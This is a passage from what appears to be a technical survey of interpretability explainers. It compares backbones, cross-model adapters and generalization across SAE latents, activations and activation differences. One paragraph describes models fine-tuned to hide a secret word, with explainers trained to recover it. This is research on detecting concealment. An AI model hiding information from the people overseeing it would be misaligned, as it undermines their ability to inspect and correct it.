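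Each prompt allowed about 6,400 attempts, so these percentages overstate how reliable a single description is. Even on prompts where both methods succeeded, only 4.3% of the descriptions from the topic-trained map named the entity, compared with 0.4% without training. The map trained on latents often just named the current token, because many latents respond to particular tokens and it had learned to report them. Training on topic vectors led the other map to ignore them. Both maps had trained on directions in the same residual stream, so compatibility between the vector and the injection point can't explain the gap. The kind of information that the training labels describe also matters.

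All of these cross-type scores come from explainers that put a small map in front of a frozen model. The researchers also fine-tuned explainers with LoRA. These did about as well as the maps on the unit type they were trained on, but the researchers report no cross-type scores for them.

### From activations to sums and differences

Explainers trained on raw activations can also read some combinations of them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders, which had learned only to reconstruct single activations, on word analogies. For the analogy "man is to woman as king is to queen", they injected

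$$v = h(\text{king}) - h(\text{man}) + h(\text{woman})$$

and checked whether the explanation mentioned "queen". With activations taken at the words themselves, it named the target in 80% to 87% of cases across four subject models, and it almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Where the activation for "king" alone never led to "queen", the combined vector still did in 77% to 82% of cases. The result was less robust at later tokens, where only the explainer for Llama-3.3-70B kept this independence from the input words.

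These vectors are easier than plain differences in one respect. Suppose every activation is the sum of a part $m$ common to all of them and a part specific to the word. The analogy adds $m$ twice and subtracts it once, so one copy is left, as in any ordinary activation. In a difference $h_1 - h_2$, $m$ cancels completely, which is why Blasi Núñez and colleagues expected differences to be unfamiliar to their explainers.

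They therefore trained two of the explainers further on a mixture of 70% analogy vectors and 30% differences between a model and copies of it fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The reward combined reconstruction with a bonus for naming the target. On copies left out of training, the explainer for Qwen2.5-7B named the secret word in 35.8% of its explanations, up from 9.2%. The explainer for Gemma 3 12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Both also improved by about six points on analogies. However, the bonus rewarded naming a single word, and training for longer descriptions might be harder.

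Karvonen and colleagues had less success with mixing types. They designed activation oracles to accept activations, activation differences and SAE vectors through the same injection formula, but trained the final versions only on activations because adding SAE latents gave mixed results that they felt did not justify the extra complexity. The oracles could still use differences without training on them, and often identified the subject that a model had been fine-tuned on. So rescaling every vector to a standard length lets an explainer accept different types, but it doesn't guarantee that training on one type helps with another.

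### Units without a published test

No one appears to have published a score for an explainer trained on SAE latents and then given the vectors of MLP neurons, transcoder features or attention outputs. Such explainers also seem untested on the weight vectors of linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Topic vectors are the closest tested substitute for steering vectors, but they represent subjects such as bananas, and researchers often want steering vectors for behaviors such as flattery.

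Attention outputs may be the easiest of these to try, because they are already sums of vectors written to the residual stream. A probe's weight vector is a read vector and may be harder to interpret than the concept it detects. A good classifier avoids directions that vary for unrelated reasons, so its weights can point well away from the direction the model uses to represent the concept. The difference between the two classes' average activations might be a better vector to inject.

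Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 93% of neurons in one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a closely matching feature in a transcoder with 256,000 features. These pairs would make a useful test of whether an explainer generalizes from transcoder features to neurons. Someone could train an explainer on the read and write vectors of transcoder features, then test it on the matching neurons with no further training. The vectors would be nearly the same, but the neurons fire about three times as often as their matching features, so the test would show how much a description misses when a unit fires more broadly. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that the descriptions would fit a neuron's strongest activations best. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on those activations, but clearly harder when the sample included weaker ones.

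## When the explainer and the subject are different models

Researchers usually build an explainer from a copy of the model it will describe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this usually works better than starting from another model. But it means that every new subject needs its own explainer, and that researchers can't use a strong model to describe a weak one. How much these limits matter depends on how much accuracy an explainer loses when it is built from a different model than its subject.

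### The privileged access hypothesis

Li and colleagues expected a loss and stated it as the *privileged access hypothesis*. Suppose several models train on the same labels for one subject, and one of them is the subject itself. The hypothesis predicts that this one will give the most accurate explanations. If $S(B, M)$ is the score of an explainer with backbone $B$ that has trained to describe subject $M$, then

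$$S(M, M) > S(B, M) \quad \text{for every } B \neq M.$$

Training changes the explainer's weights but not the subject's, so a self-explainer learns to describe the model as it was before this training.

Every explainer in these comparisons was trained on the subject model's own latents, so the results are evidence about which backbone to use for an explainer. They don't test whether an explainer trained on one subject model works on another without retraining.

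### Other backbones for Llama-3.1-8B

Li and colleagues chose backbones that differ from the subject in as few ways as possible. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and very similar training, but lacks the later pretraining on long and multilingual texts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the subject after instruction tuning. Llama-3.1-70B belongs to the same family but has 80 layers instead of 32 and a residual stream twice as wide. Qwen3-8B is about the subject's size, but another developer trained it on different data.

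The Qwen and 70B explainers received each vector $v$ as $\Pi_l v$, where $\Pi_l$ is a linear map specific to layer $l$ of the subject. The maps were randomly initialized and trained together with the explainer. Li and colleagues say the map was necessary because the hidden sizes differ, which is true of the 70B model but not of Qwen3-8B, which has the same hidden size as Llama-3.1-8B (4,096).

For the 70B model, they also tried a better starting point. They ran ordinary web text through both models and fit each map to minimize

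$$\lVert h^{(B)}_{l,t} - \Pi_l\, h^{(M)}_{l,t} \rVert_2,$$

the distance between the backbone's activation at token $t$ and the subject's activation after mapping. This step needs no labels. All scores in the table are multiplied by 100, and the last three columns are simulation scores.

| Backbone | Judge score, latents | Latents | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
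| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fit on text | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, random map | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

On held-out latents, the three 8B Llama models have judge scores within a point of each other, and the differences are not statistically significant. Qwen scores about 6 points lower. The 70B model scores 12 points lower when it starts from random maps, despite having almost nine times as many parameters as the subject. Starting from fitted maps recovers 10 of those points, and it removes the gap in the simulation score for latents.

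The random-map result probably understates what the larger model can do. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model with LoRA and also updated its maps through low-rank additions, so training could correct each random map along only a limited number of directions. When the subject served as its own backbone and needed no map, it scored 76.0 with LoRA and 76.2 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA by itself did little harm.

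### Why the gap grows on full activations

The backbone matters far more for full activations and activation differences, which were not in the training data, than for latents. Qwen's simulation score is 90% of the self-explainer's for latents, 42% for full activations and 38% for differences. On full activations, even the 70B explainer with fitted maps scores 33.8, below nearest-neighbor lookup at 38.9.

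Qwen does no better on differences between two activations than on full activations. The 70B explainer with fitted maps shows the same pattern, with 68% of the self-explainer's score on full activations and 64% on differences. These results are evidence against one possible cause of the weaker performance on full activations, which is that they share a large common component that decoder directions lack and that an explainer might misread. That component mostly cancels in a difference, so scores should be higher there if it were the cause.

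A more likely cause is that training on labels teaches the map too little. Since an activation is roughly a sum of decoder directions, $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, and the map is linear,

$$\Pi_l h \approx \sum_i z_i\, \Pi_l d_i.$$

If the map sent every Llama direction to the Qwen direction with the same meaning, it would also turn a Llama activation into something like a Qwen activation. But training on labels only requires the explainer to distinguish each mapped latent well enough to name it, which it could learn to do even if the map sent "ducks" to a direction that had no meaning in Qwen before training. The explainer might then be unable to interpret a sum of many such directions.

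A self-explainer doesn't have this problem, because its backbone processes full activations whenever it runs on text. It can also fall back on an existing ability when training doesn't cover a vector, since Llama-3.1-8B could interpret its own activations fairly well even before explainer training. Qwen hasn't processed Llama's activations before, so it has to learn to explain them entirely from the labels.

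The fitted maps support this account. They exposed the 70B explainer to full activations before it was trained on any labels, and they helped most with the types of input it had learned little about from the labels. Its simulation score rose by 14% on latents, but by a factor of 2.7 on full activations and 1.7 on differences. Li and colleagues didn't try fitted maps with Qwen, so Qwen's low scores reflect both a different backbone and a random starting map.

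Choosing a backbone by its score on held-out latents can mislead. On those latents, Qwen looks like a reasonable substitute for Llama because its judge score is well above lookup's. But on the other two kinds of vector, it does worse than using no trained explainer.

### Similarity or identity

Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the subject's. They measured the resemblance in two ways. The first is the average dot product between the two models' activations on the same text, at the same layer and token:

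$$s_{\text{dot}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,l,t}\,\langle h^{(B)}_{l,t}(x),\, h^{(M)}_{l,t}(x) \rangle.$$

They report it as a percentage, so they presumably rescaled the vectors to unit length. The second measure takes a latent's direction $v$ and the texts that activate the latent most. It asks whether the two models' activations line up with $v$ at the same tokens:

$$s_{\text{pattern}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid v}\,\text{corr}_t\!\left(\langle h^{(B)}_{l,t}(x), v \rangle,\ \langle h^{(M)}_{l,t}(x), v \rangle\right).$$

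| Backbone | Dot product | Latent pattern | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject | 100% | 100% | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fit on text | 21.5% | 54.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.1 |

The subject's similarity to itself is 100% by definition. Scores on full activations fall in the same order as both measures.

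Llama-3-8B is the most informative case. Its weights differ from the subject's, so it should do worse if the hypothesis is right, but it ties with the subject on all four scores. With standard errors below one point, any advantage from being the same model is too small to detect here and can't be more than about two points. Qwen's losses are several times larger than that.

The similarity of the two models also explains the tie. Two models trained from separate random starting points would not normally share 97% of their directions, so Llama-3.1-8B almost certainly began as a continuation of Llama-3-8B. For an explainer that reads vectors, the older model is nearly the same as the subject. The tie shows that a very similar model can explain the subject as well as the subject itself can, but not whether the subject would do better than a less similar model.

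Both measures also have the weakness of comparing the models coordinate by coordinate. Suppose one model represents ducks along its first coordinate and rivers along its second, and another model does the reverse. On a text about ducks, their activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a dot product of zero, even though the two models hold the same information and swapping one model's coordinates would make the activations identical. Qwen's 0.1% is therefore what one would expect from any independently trained model. It doesn't show that Qwen represents different concepts or that a good map between the models is impossible.

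Qwen's similarity figure is also not comparable with the 70B model's, which Li and colleagues measured after applying the fitted maps. Their formula, as written, pairs layers with the same number, so it matches layer 16 of 32 in the subject with layer 16 of 80 in the larger model. Pairing layers at the same relative depth might have raised the similarity and perhaps the explainer's score.

"Privileged access" is a misleading name for an advantage of this kind, because both explainers have the same access and differ in how well they can interpret what they receive. The self-explainer gets a vector from the researchers instead of inspecting its own states, and Qwen gets the same vector through a map. The map is a random square matrix, so it almost certainly loses no information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a related point about models that report on their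 own states. A model that classifies the sentiment of a text also uses its own hidden states, and nobody takes that as evidence of introspection.

Two experiments could test whether Llama-3.1-8B's advantage in explaining itself comes from similarity between explainer and subject or from their being the same model. Researchers could train Llama-3.1-8B on its own latents after passing them through the kind of random map that Qwen received. If its scores fell to Qwen's level, the advantage would come from familiar coordinates. They could also give Qwen a map fit on text. If Qwen then came close to the self-explainer on full activations, being the same model would account for little of the advantage.

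### The Gemma-2-9B replication

Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with Gemma-2-9B as the subject, using only judge scores on held-out latents.

| Backbone | Judge score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, the subject | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |

As before, the subject beats a backbone from another family, this time by 9 points. The Llama explainer is hardly better than nearest-neighbor lookup.

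But the instruction-tuned Gemma learned to describe Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B itself did, by almost 14 points, which contradicts the hypothesis as stated. Li and colleagues attribute this to general abilities that instruction tuning adds, which here outweigh a slight loss of similarity to the subject. That is plausible, because instruction tuning teaches tasks like writing a short description on request.

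Instruction tuning doesn't always help this much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched its base model on the judge score and did slightly worse on all three simulation scores. The Gemma comparison has no simulation scores, so Gemma's large gain could partly reflect descriptions closer in style to the reference labels. The comparison also doesn't cover full activations, where the choice of backbone mattered most for Llama.

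Results from the two subjects support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis: an explainer needs a backbone that already uses nearly the same directions as the subject, and the most capable such backbone may be best. The subject's instruction-tuned version is therefore a sensible default.

### Tests that do not depend on shared directions

Tasks in which the explainer reads no vector would give stronger evidence that being the same model as the subject helps, since familiar coordinates can't help there. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how an answer would change if researchers swapped an internal activation or removed a hint from the prompt. Each model predicted its own changes better than the other did. For Qwen's changes, Qwen got 64% exact matches on swaps against Llama's 54%, and 83% against 58% on hints.

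The hint task involves no injected vector, so its result is the best evidence in the paper for something beyond shared directions. Later work has not consistently reproduced it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used the same two model families on a broader task, predicting whether a given edit to a real prompt would change the subject model's behavior. For each subject, they trained both models on the same 23,944 examples. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model predicted it.

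They are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. The effect may be fragile, or a broad task may need more data because both models must learn how the subject generally behaves before a model's special knowledge of itself can help. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also trained Llama and Qwen to explain each other's behavior and found no consistent advantage for either model on itself.

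Other results favor the hypothesis. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own behavior with explanations of the same behavior from models in other families. The models' own explanations were more useful for predicting what they would do, even when the other models were stronger. Some of these models might have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write any.

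In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a hint would change its answer, but took the training labels from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct labels for the two models agree on only 53% of questions. A second term in the loss kept Qwen's ordinary answers close to what they had been before training. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's.

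Qwen explained its own behavior less accurately when trained on Llama's labels (69%) than when trained on its own (88%). When the researchers trained Qwen on its own labels without the second loss term, its explanations fit its original behavior better than its current behavior. Still, shared directions can't explain why labels about Llama taught Qwen to report on itself. When Guo and colleagues replaced activations inside a Qwen model trained on its own labels, changes in its answers correlated closely with changes in its explanations ($r = 0.89$), which suggests that the same internal computation contributes to both.

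That kind of self-knowledge probably contributes little to describing an SAE latent. A model can predict its own answer by working out part of it and reporting that part, but a description of a latent has to cover all the texts that activate the latent, and the explainer sees none of them. So even if the behavioral results hold up, they aren't strong evidence that a self-explainer has any advantage on latents beyond its familiarity with the directions.

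### Learning from fewer labels

The choice of backbone matters most when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen explainers for the subject Llama-3.1-8B on subsets of different sizes. The table shows the percentage of its final score that each method reached with 1,024 labeled latents per layer (0.8% of the full set).

| Method | Judge score, latents | Simulation, latents | Full activations | Activation differences |
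|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B explainer | 71% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B explainer | 35% | 24% | 46% | 66% |
| Nearest-neighbor lookup | 55% | 56% | 55% | 75% |

The table understates the gap because each percentage is relative to a different final score. With 0.8% of the training set, the Llama explainer's judge score is about 54 and Qwen's is about 25. That gap of almost 30 points narrows to 6 with the full training set. Qwen's score of 25 is also below the scores for lookup (about 32) and untrained Llama (40).

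Qwen's slow start is probably due in large part to its maps. Each of 31 layers has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so about 520 million numbers must be learned from the labels. 1,024 directions can span at most a quarter of a 4,096-dimensional space. Training provides little or no information about how to map the part of a new latent's direction that lies outside that span, so the map stays close to its random start there. The full training set has more than enough directions to cover the whole space.

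If this is right, the saving comes largely from not having to learn a map. Researchers could then get much of it with another backbone by first fitting the map on unlabeled text, as Meng and colleagues did for their adapters. Li and colleagues don't report a learning curve for the 70B explainer with fitted maps. Such a curve would show how many labels a larger backbone needs once it no longer has to learn the map.

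## Reusing one explainer on a new subject model through an adapter

The explainers in the previous comparison were all trained on the model they described. An adapter lets researchers use an existing explainer on a new subject model without changing the explainer.

### Fitting a map on shared text

Because separately trained models use different directions for the same concepts, an explainer that receives another model's "ducks" vector unchanged might describe rivers.

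However, both models can process the same text. Given "The ducks swam off", each produces an activation at "ducks", and both activations represent the same word in the same context. Many such pairs of activations show how one model's activation space corresponds to the other's.

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) checks that this correspondence is real by fitting linear maps for 20 pairings of models. The maps explained about half of the variance in the second model's activations ($R^2 \approx 0.50$). When the researchers shuffled the activation pairs so that the two activations came from different texts, $R^2$ fell to about −0.22, which is worse than always predicting the average.

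### Mapping a direction

Meng and colleagues used this method to let their explainer for Gemma 3 27B read SAE latents from the 1B and 4B models of the same family. Their adapter is

$$A(x) = Wx + b,$$

and they chose $W$ and $b$ to minimize the average of $\lVert Wx_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$. Here $x_i$ is the small model's activation at token $i$ of some text and $y_i$ is the 27B model's activation at the same token.

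They fit the adapter on activations, but the explainer needs decoder directions, which are not activations of any text. The right way to map a direction follows from what a latent does. When it fires, it adds its decoder direction $v$ to the activation $h$, so the adapter's output changes by

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = (Wh + Wv + b) - (Wh + b) = Wv.$$

Both $h$ and $b$ cancel. The change is the same for every text, and $Wv$ is the vector to inject.

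Take two invented models with two coordinates each, and four texts.

| Text mentions | Small model, $x$ | Large model, $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Ducks | (2, 0) | (3, 5) |
| A river | (0, 3) | (6, 1) |
| Ducks on a river | (2, 3) | (6, 5) |

The text that mentions neither gives $b = (3, 1)$. Mentioning ducks moves the small model's activation by (2, 0) and the large model's by (0, 4). Mentioning a river moves them by (0, 3) and (3, 0). Therefore

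$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which also gives the correct activation for the ducks on a river. A "ducks" latent in the small model has $v = (1, 0)$, and $Wv = (0, 2)$ points along the large model's direction for ducks. If we kept the bias, we would get (3, 3), which is halfway between ducks and rivers. In a real model the bias can be much longer than $Wv$. All the latents would then point in nearly the same direction, and the explainer would describe them all in much the same way.

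A full activation needs the bias, because the large model's activations contain it. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had already moved probes and steering vectors between models with the matrix alone. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a similar steering method that maps back only the change the steering vector causes.

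The cancellation works only if the adapter is linear apart from the bias. With a nonlinear adapter, $A(h + v) - A(h)$ depends on $h$, so a latent has no single mapped direction.

### The 27B explainer on smaller Gemma models

Meng and colleagues trained one adapter from layer 7 of the 1B model and another from layer 9 of the 4B model. Both map to layer 16 of the 27B model, where the explainer receives its vectors. All three layers are about a quarter of the way through their models. They used educational web pages as training text, and the final adapters had trained on roughly 25 million and 33 million pairs of activations.

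The table compares the 27B explainer and its adapter with native explainers by their reference agreement on the same test latents. The native explainers were built from the small models themselves and trained on 24,000 labeled latents.

| Latents from | Explainer | Main set | Strict set | Low-index set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Native | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
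| Gemma 3 4B | Native | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

For the 1B model, the two explainers are about equally good. They differ by six latents out of 1,000 on the main set, and a native explainer trained on only 12,000 labels did better than both, at 19.6%. The adapter's lead on the strict set is larger but could still be chance. For the 4B model, the adapter does worse than the native explainer on all three sets, though it scores 87% as high on the main set.

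The adapters' scores on the low-index set are probably a little too high, because Meng and colleagues tested each adapter on that set every 1,000 training steps and kept the best version. Their method therefore used 200 labeled latents from each small model, though not to fit the map.

The pattern probably arises because mapping loses some information, while the 27B explainer is better at naming what remains. These effects roughly cancel for the 1B model, whose native explainer is weak, but not for the 4B model. The 27B explainer reaches 52.3% on its own model's latents, but those are different latents, so the drop to 32.8% doesn't measure the loss from mapping. If fine-tuning the 27B explainer on labeled, mapped 4B directions raised its score well above 37.6%, that would show that the mapped vectors contain information the frozen explainer had failed to use.

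The test was also easy in several ways. The models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, so their activations line up token by token. Meng and colleagues ran each configuration once and tried only layers at matching relative depths.

Pairing layers at the same relative depth may not be the best choice. Chen, Merullo and colleagues chose a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated most with it. The best match for the middle of GPT-2 small was 42% of the way through GPT-2 medium, and the best match for the middle of Pythia-70M was a third of the way through Pythia-160M.

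### What a linear map preserves

Model stitching runs the lower layers of one model, maps the resulting activation into a second model, and runs the second model's upper layers to predict the next token. If the predictions stay good, the map has kept the information needed for prediction in a form the second model can use.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained a map in each direction between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They trained each map to match the other model's activations and to undo the other map. The table shows the next-token loss for two of their three pairs, where lower is better.

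| Path of the activation | GPT-2 small and medium | Gemma-2 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| Larger model alone | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Smaller to larger | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Smaller to larger and back | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| Larger to smaller and back | 2.81 | 2.66 |

Mapping an activation from Gemma-2 2B to the 9B model and back hardly changed the 2B model's predictions, so the map preserved nearly all the information the 2B model uses. Yet when the 9B model's upper layers received the same mapped activation, they predicted much worse than the 2B model alone, so the larger model couldn't use all of that information. Meng and colleagues' adapters may have the same problem, since they also map from smaller to larger Gemma models. The problem isn't universal, since it didn't occur with GPT-2.

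In the other direction, going from the 9B model to the 2B model and back raised the 9B model's loss by 13%. A linear map into a narrower space has to discard some directions. This direction of transfer matters because a small explainer that could explain a large subject model would save the most computing.

Average scores can also hide large differences between latents. Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved SAE latents from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium and found that structural latents, which respond to sentence form, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents, which respond to topics such as food, tended to transfer either well or badly. If Gemma behaves similarly, the adapter's 32.8% could combine latents that the explainer explains almost as well as native ones with others that it can't explain at all.

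A close numerical fit doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use a vector. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own, but substituting them lowered its accuracy on multi-step questions from 8.8% to 0.3%. Rescaling the vectors to the right length raised accuracy only to 0.8%. Mapped activations from the wrong question did about equally badly, so the mapped activations seem to have given the model almost no information specific to the question.

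Pythia had to continue a computation from the mapped activations, which is harder than an explainer's task of describing what a vector represents. Still, a map can probably reach a high cosine similarity by predicting the component that all activations share, and that component cancels out of a decoder direction. Researchers should therefore judge an adapter by the descriptions the explainer produces with it, as Meng and colleagues did.

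*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports even weaker results for middle layers. Linear maps between unrelated models produced correct answers only at the last few blocks, and accuracy was zero from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. However, the researchers sent the mapped vectors through the target model's output layer, which normally receives final-layer activations. An explainer trained on middle layers might still be able to read the mapped vectors.

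### Training the adapter through the explainer

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes an adapter trained on whether the explainer writes the right text, not on how well the adapter reproduces the backbone's activations. The subject model and the backbone therefore don't need the same tokenizer, and the researchers don't have to choose a matching layer in the backbone.

The adapter turns one activation into 64 *soft tokens*, which are vectors that take the place of word embeddings but don't have to correspond to any word. A linear layer first expands the activation into eight vectors. Sixty-four learned queries then collect information from these through two attention blocks, and each query becomes one soft token. This adapter has about 241 million parameters. Training has two stages:

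1. **Text inversion.** The backbone is frozen, and the adapter learns to produce soft tokens $z$ from which the backbone can reproduce the text up to the token where the activation was taken. For a text with tokens $t_0, \dots, t_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p(t_j \mid z, t_0, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

2. **Question answering.** The adapter and a LoRA on the backbone train together on about 950,000 questions, such as "What country is this place located in?". The explainer receives the question and the soft tokens but never the text.

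Adapter-only transfer reuses the LoRA from one subject and trains a new adapter from scratch for another. Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers from the texts, without using any subject's activations, so the same set works for every subject.

### Results across model families

The main test used activations from 1,500 short texts. The table shows BERTScores with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the subject model. This version of BERTScore can be negative for unrelated answers.

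| Explainer | Trained on Llama's activations | Classification | Facts | Gist | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter and LoRA | 0.353 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adapter only | 0.321 | 0.381 | 0.308 | 0.346 |
| Activation oracle built from Llama | LoRA | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| SelfIE on Llama | Nothing | −0.006 | −0.285 | −0.005 | −0.136 |

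Self-decoding is better than cross-decoding with Qwen by only 0.010 overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.020. The Llama explainer has twice as many parameters, so this small gap isn't clear support for the privileged access hypothesis. With Gemma 3 4B as the subject, the difference is −0.004, and its interval also includes zero.

Li and colleagues found a far larger gap on full activations, but they trained their map for Qwen only on labeled latents, whereas this adapter was trained on activations from hundreds of thousands of texts. The contrast fits the idea that Qwen did badly in their test because its map was poor.

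Adapter-only transfer lowers performance by another 0.023, though reusing a stronger LoRA might have narrowed the gap. According to an appendix, the original run with Qwen3-4B as its own subject used an older recipe with a smaller LoRA, and the Llama test may have reused that LoRA.

The same caveat applies in the opposite direction. With Qwen3-4B as the subject, adapter-only transfer from Llama scored 0.347, and full training scored 0.344. The fully trained explainer probably had the smaller LoRA, so the similar scores may not mean that transfer loses nothing.

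It is also unclear how much the reused LoRA contributes. The new adapter has almost twice as many trainable parameters as the LoRA (132 million) and may relearn some of the question-answering task. Training an adapter the same way for a Qwen backbone with no LoRA would show how much the explainer's earlier training helps.

Qwen3-4B also served as the explainer for subject models from other families, scoring 0.354 on Gemma 3 4B, 0.355 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B. These explainers were trained in full on each subject, so the scores show that one backbone can learn to explain different models. The paper tests adapter-only transfer just between Llama and Qwen.

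Larger backbones generally did better. On Llama's activations, BERTScore rose from 0.323 with Qwen3-0.6B to 0.369 with the 4B model and 0.388 with the 14B model. The 8B model scored 0.368, about the same as the 4B model, but did better on the three measures of word and character overlap.

All of these explainers make many mistakes. Two judge models rated the Qwen3-4B explainer's answers about its own activations. For factual questions, they found the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of answers, but the details in only 24% to 30%. In one case, the text said that Syria had redeployed its forces in Lebanon, but the explainer described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp. Because correct details are rare even in self-decoding, average scores may understate how much detail is lost when the subject model changes. Self-decoding also beat cross-decoding most consistently on factual questions.

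### A shared space for several models

With separate adapters, each explainer needs its own map from every subject, so four explainers and ten subjects would need 40 maps. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoid this by connecting each model to a shared space, with one linear map in and one out. They used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B to learn the space and two small networks shared by all models. They then froze the space and the networks, and connected each further model by training only its two maps.

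Their method doesn't need the models to share a tokenizer. They cut each text at a point where every tokenizer has a token boundary, then pair the activations at the last token before the cut. Such points are easy to find, because each tokenizer they checked had a boundary at 99.8% or more of the points where the other models' tokenizers had one.

They tested the shared space with a published natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, which they left unchanged. They mapped activations from other models into the shared space and from there into layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, where the autoencoder's verbalizer could turn them into explanations. The texts came from nine categories, such as math problems, toxic comments and film reviews. They then tested whether a simple classifier, trained on explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, could identify each text's category from the explanations of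 the other models' activations.

| Source of the activations | Correct category |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder's own subject | 95.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, connected later | 84.9% |

This is the best evidence so far that a frozen explainer can interpret activations from other model families. The activations came from halfway through each model, but layer 20 is about 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, so matching relative depth doesn't seem necessary.

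But an explanation needs little detail to be sorted into one of nine categories. For one medical text, the explanation of Qwen2.5-7B's own activation mentioned cancer prevention trials. The explanation from SmolLM2's activation mentioned prostate cancer imaging, and the one from OLMo's mentioned a debate about cancer and diet. All three would count as correct if the classifier only needed to recognize a medical article.

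OLMo's score also hides a failure on sentiment texts. The classifier recognized only 6% of them, compared with at least 86% of the texts in every other category. A classifier that read the shared space directly didn't have this problem, so the information was lost later, either in the mapping to Qwen2.5-7B's space or in the explanation.

An explainer built on another model may also fill gaps with its backbone's knowledge and so misreport the subject model. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they passed an activation from Llama to Qwen's upper layers. The combined model predicted the same next token as Qwen alone about 87% of the time, and when asked to complete a sentence about which AI model it was, it named itself Qwen.

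### Which models can connect

Kim and colleagues included only models that passed a test. They fit a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the correct activation, out of 4,096, was the closest to the mapped one. It was the closest at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates, but less than 5% of the time for the other five (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B, Phi-3.5-mini and Apertus-8B).

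The high scores above therefore come from models already known to fit. Oddly, nothing fell in between, and failing the test doesn't prove that a model is incompatible. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports useful results with a nonlinear adapter on Gemma 3 4B and a larger Yi model. Perhaps these models need a nonlinear map, or a few unusually large coordinates distorted the linear fit. Training a nonlinear adapter on the same pairs of activations would help distinguish these explanations.

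The amount of text needed depends on how fine the distinctions have to be. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports that linear maps trained on 128 texts picked the right match among 32 candidates 70% to 97% of the time. For OLMo, Kim and colleagues reached about 89% accuracy among 3,600 candidates after training on 3,000 positions, and 99.6% after 10,000.

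Fitting an adapter for SAE latents probably requires far more than 10,000 positions. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will usually be absent from a sample that small, so the fit would have no direct evidence about where to map that latent's direction. The same latent would appear about 250 times in the 25 million pairs used to fit Meng and colleagues' smaller adapter.

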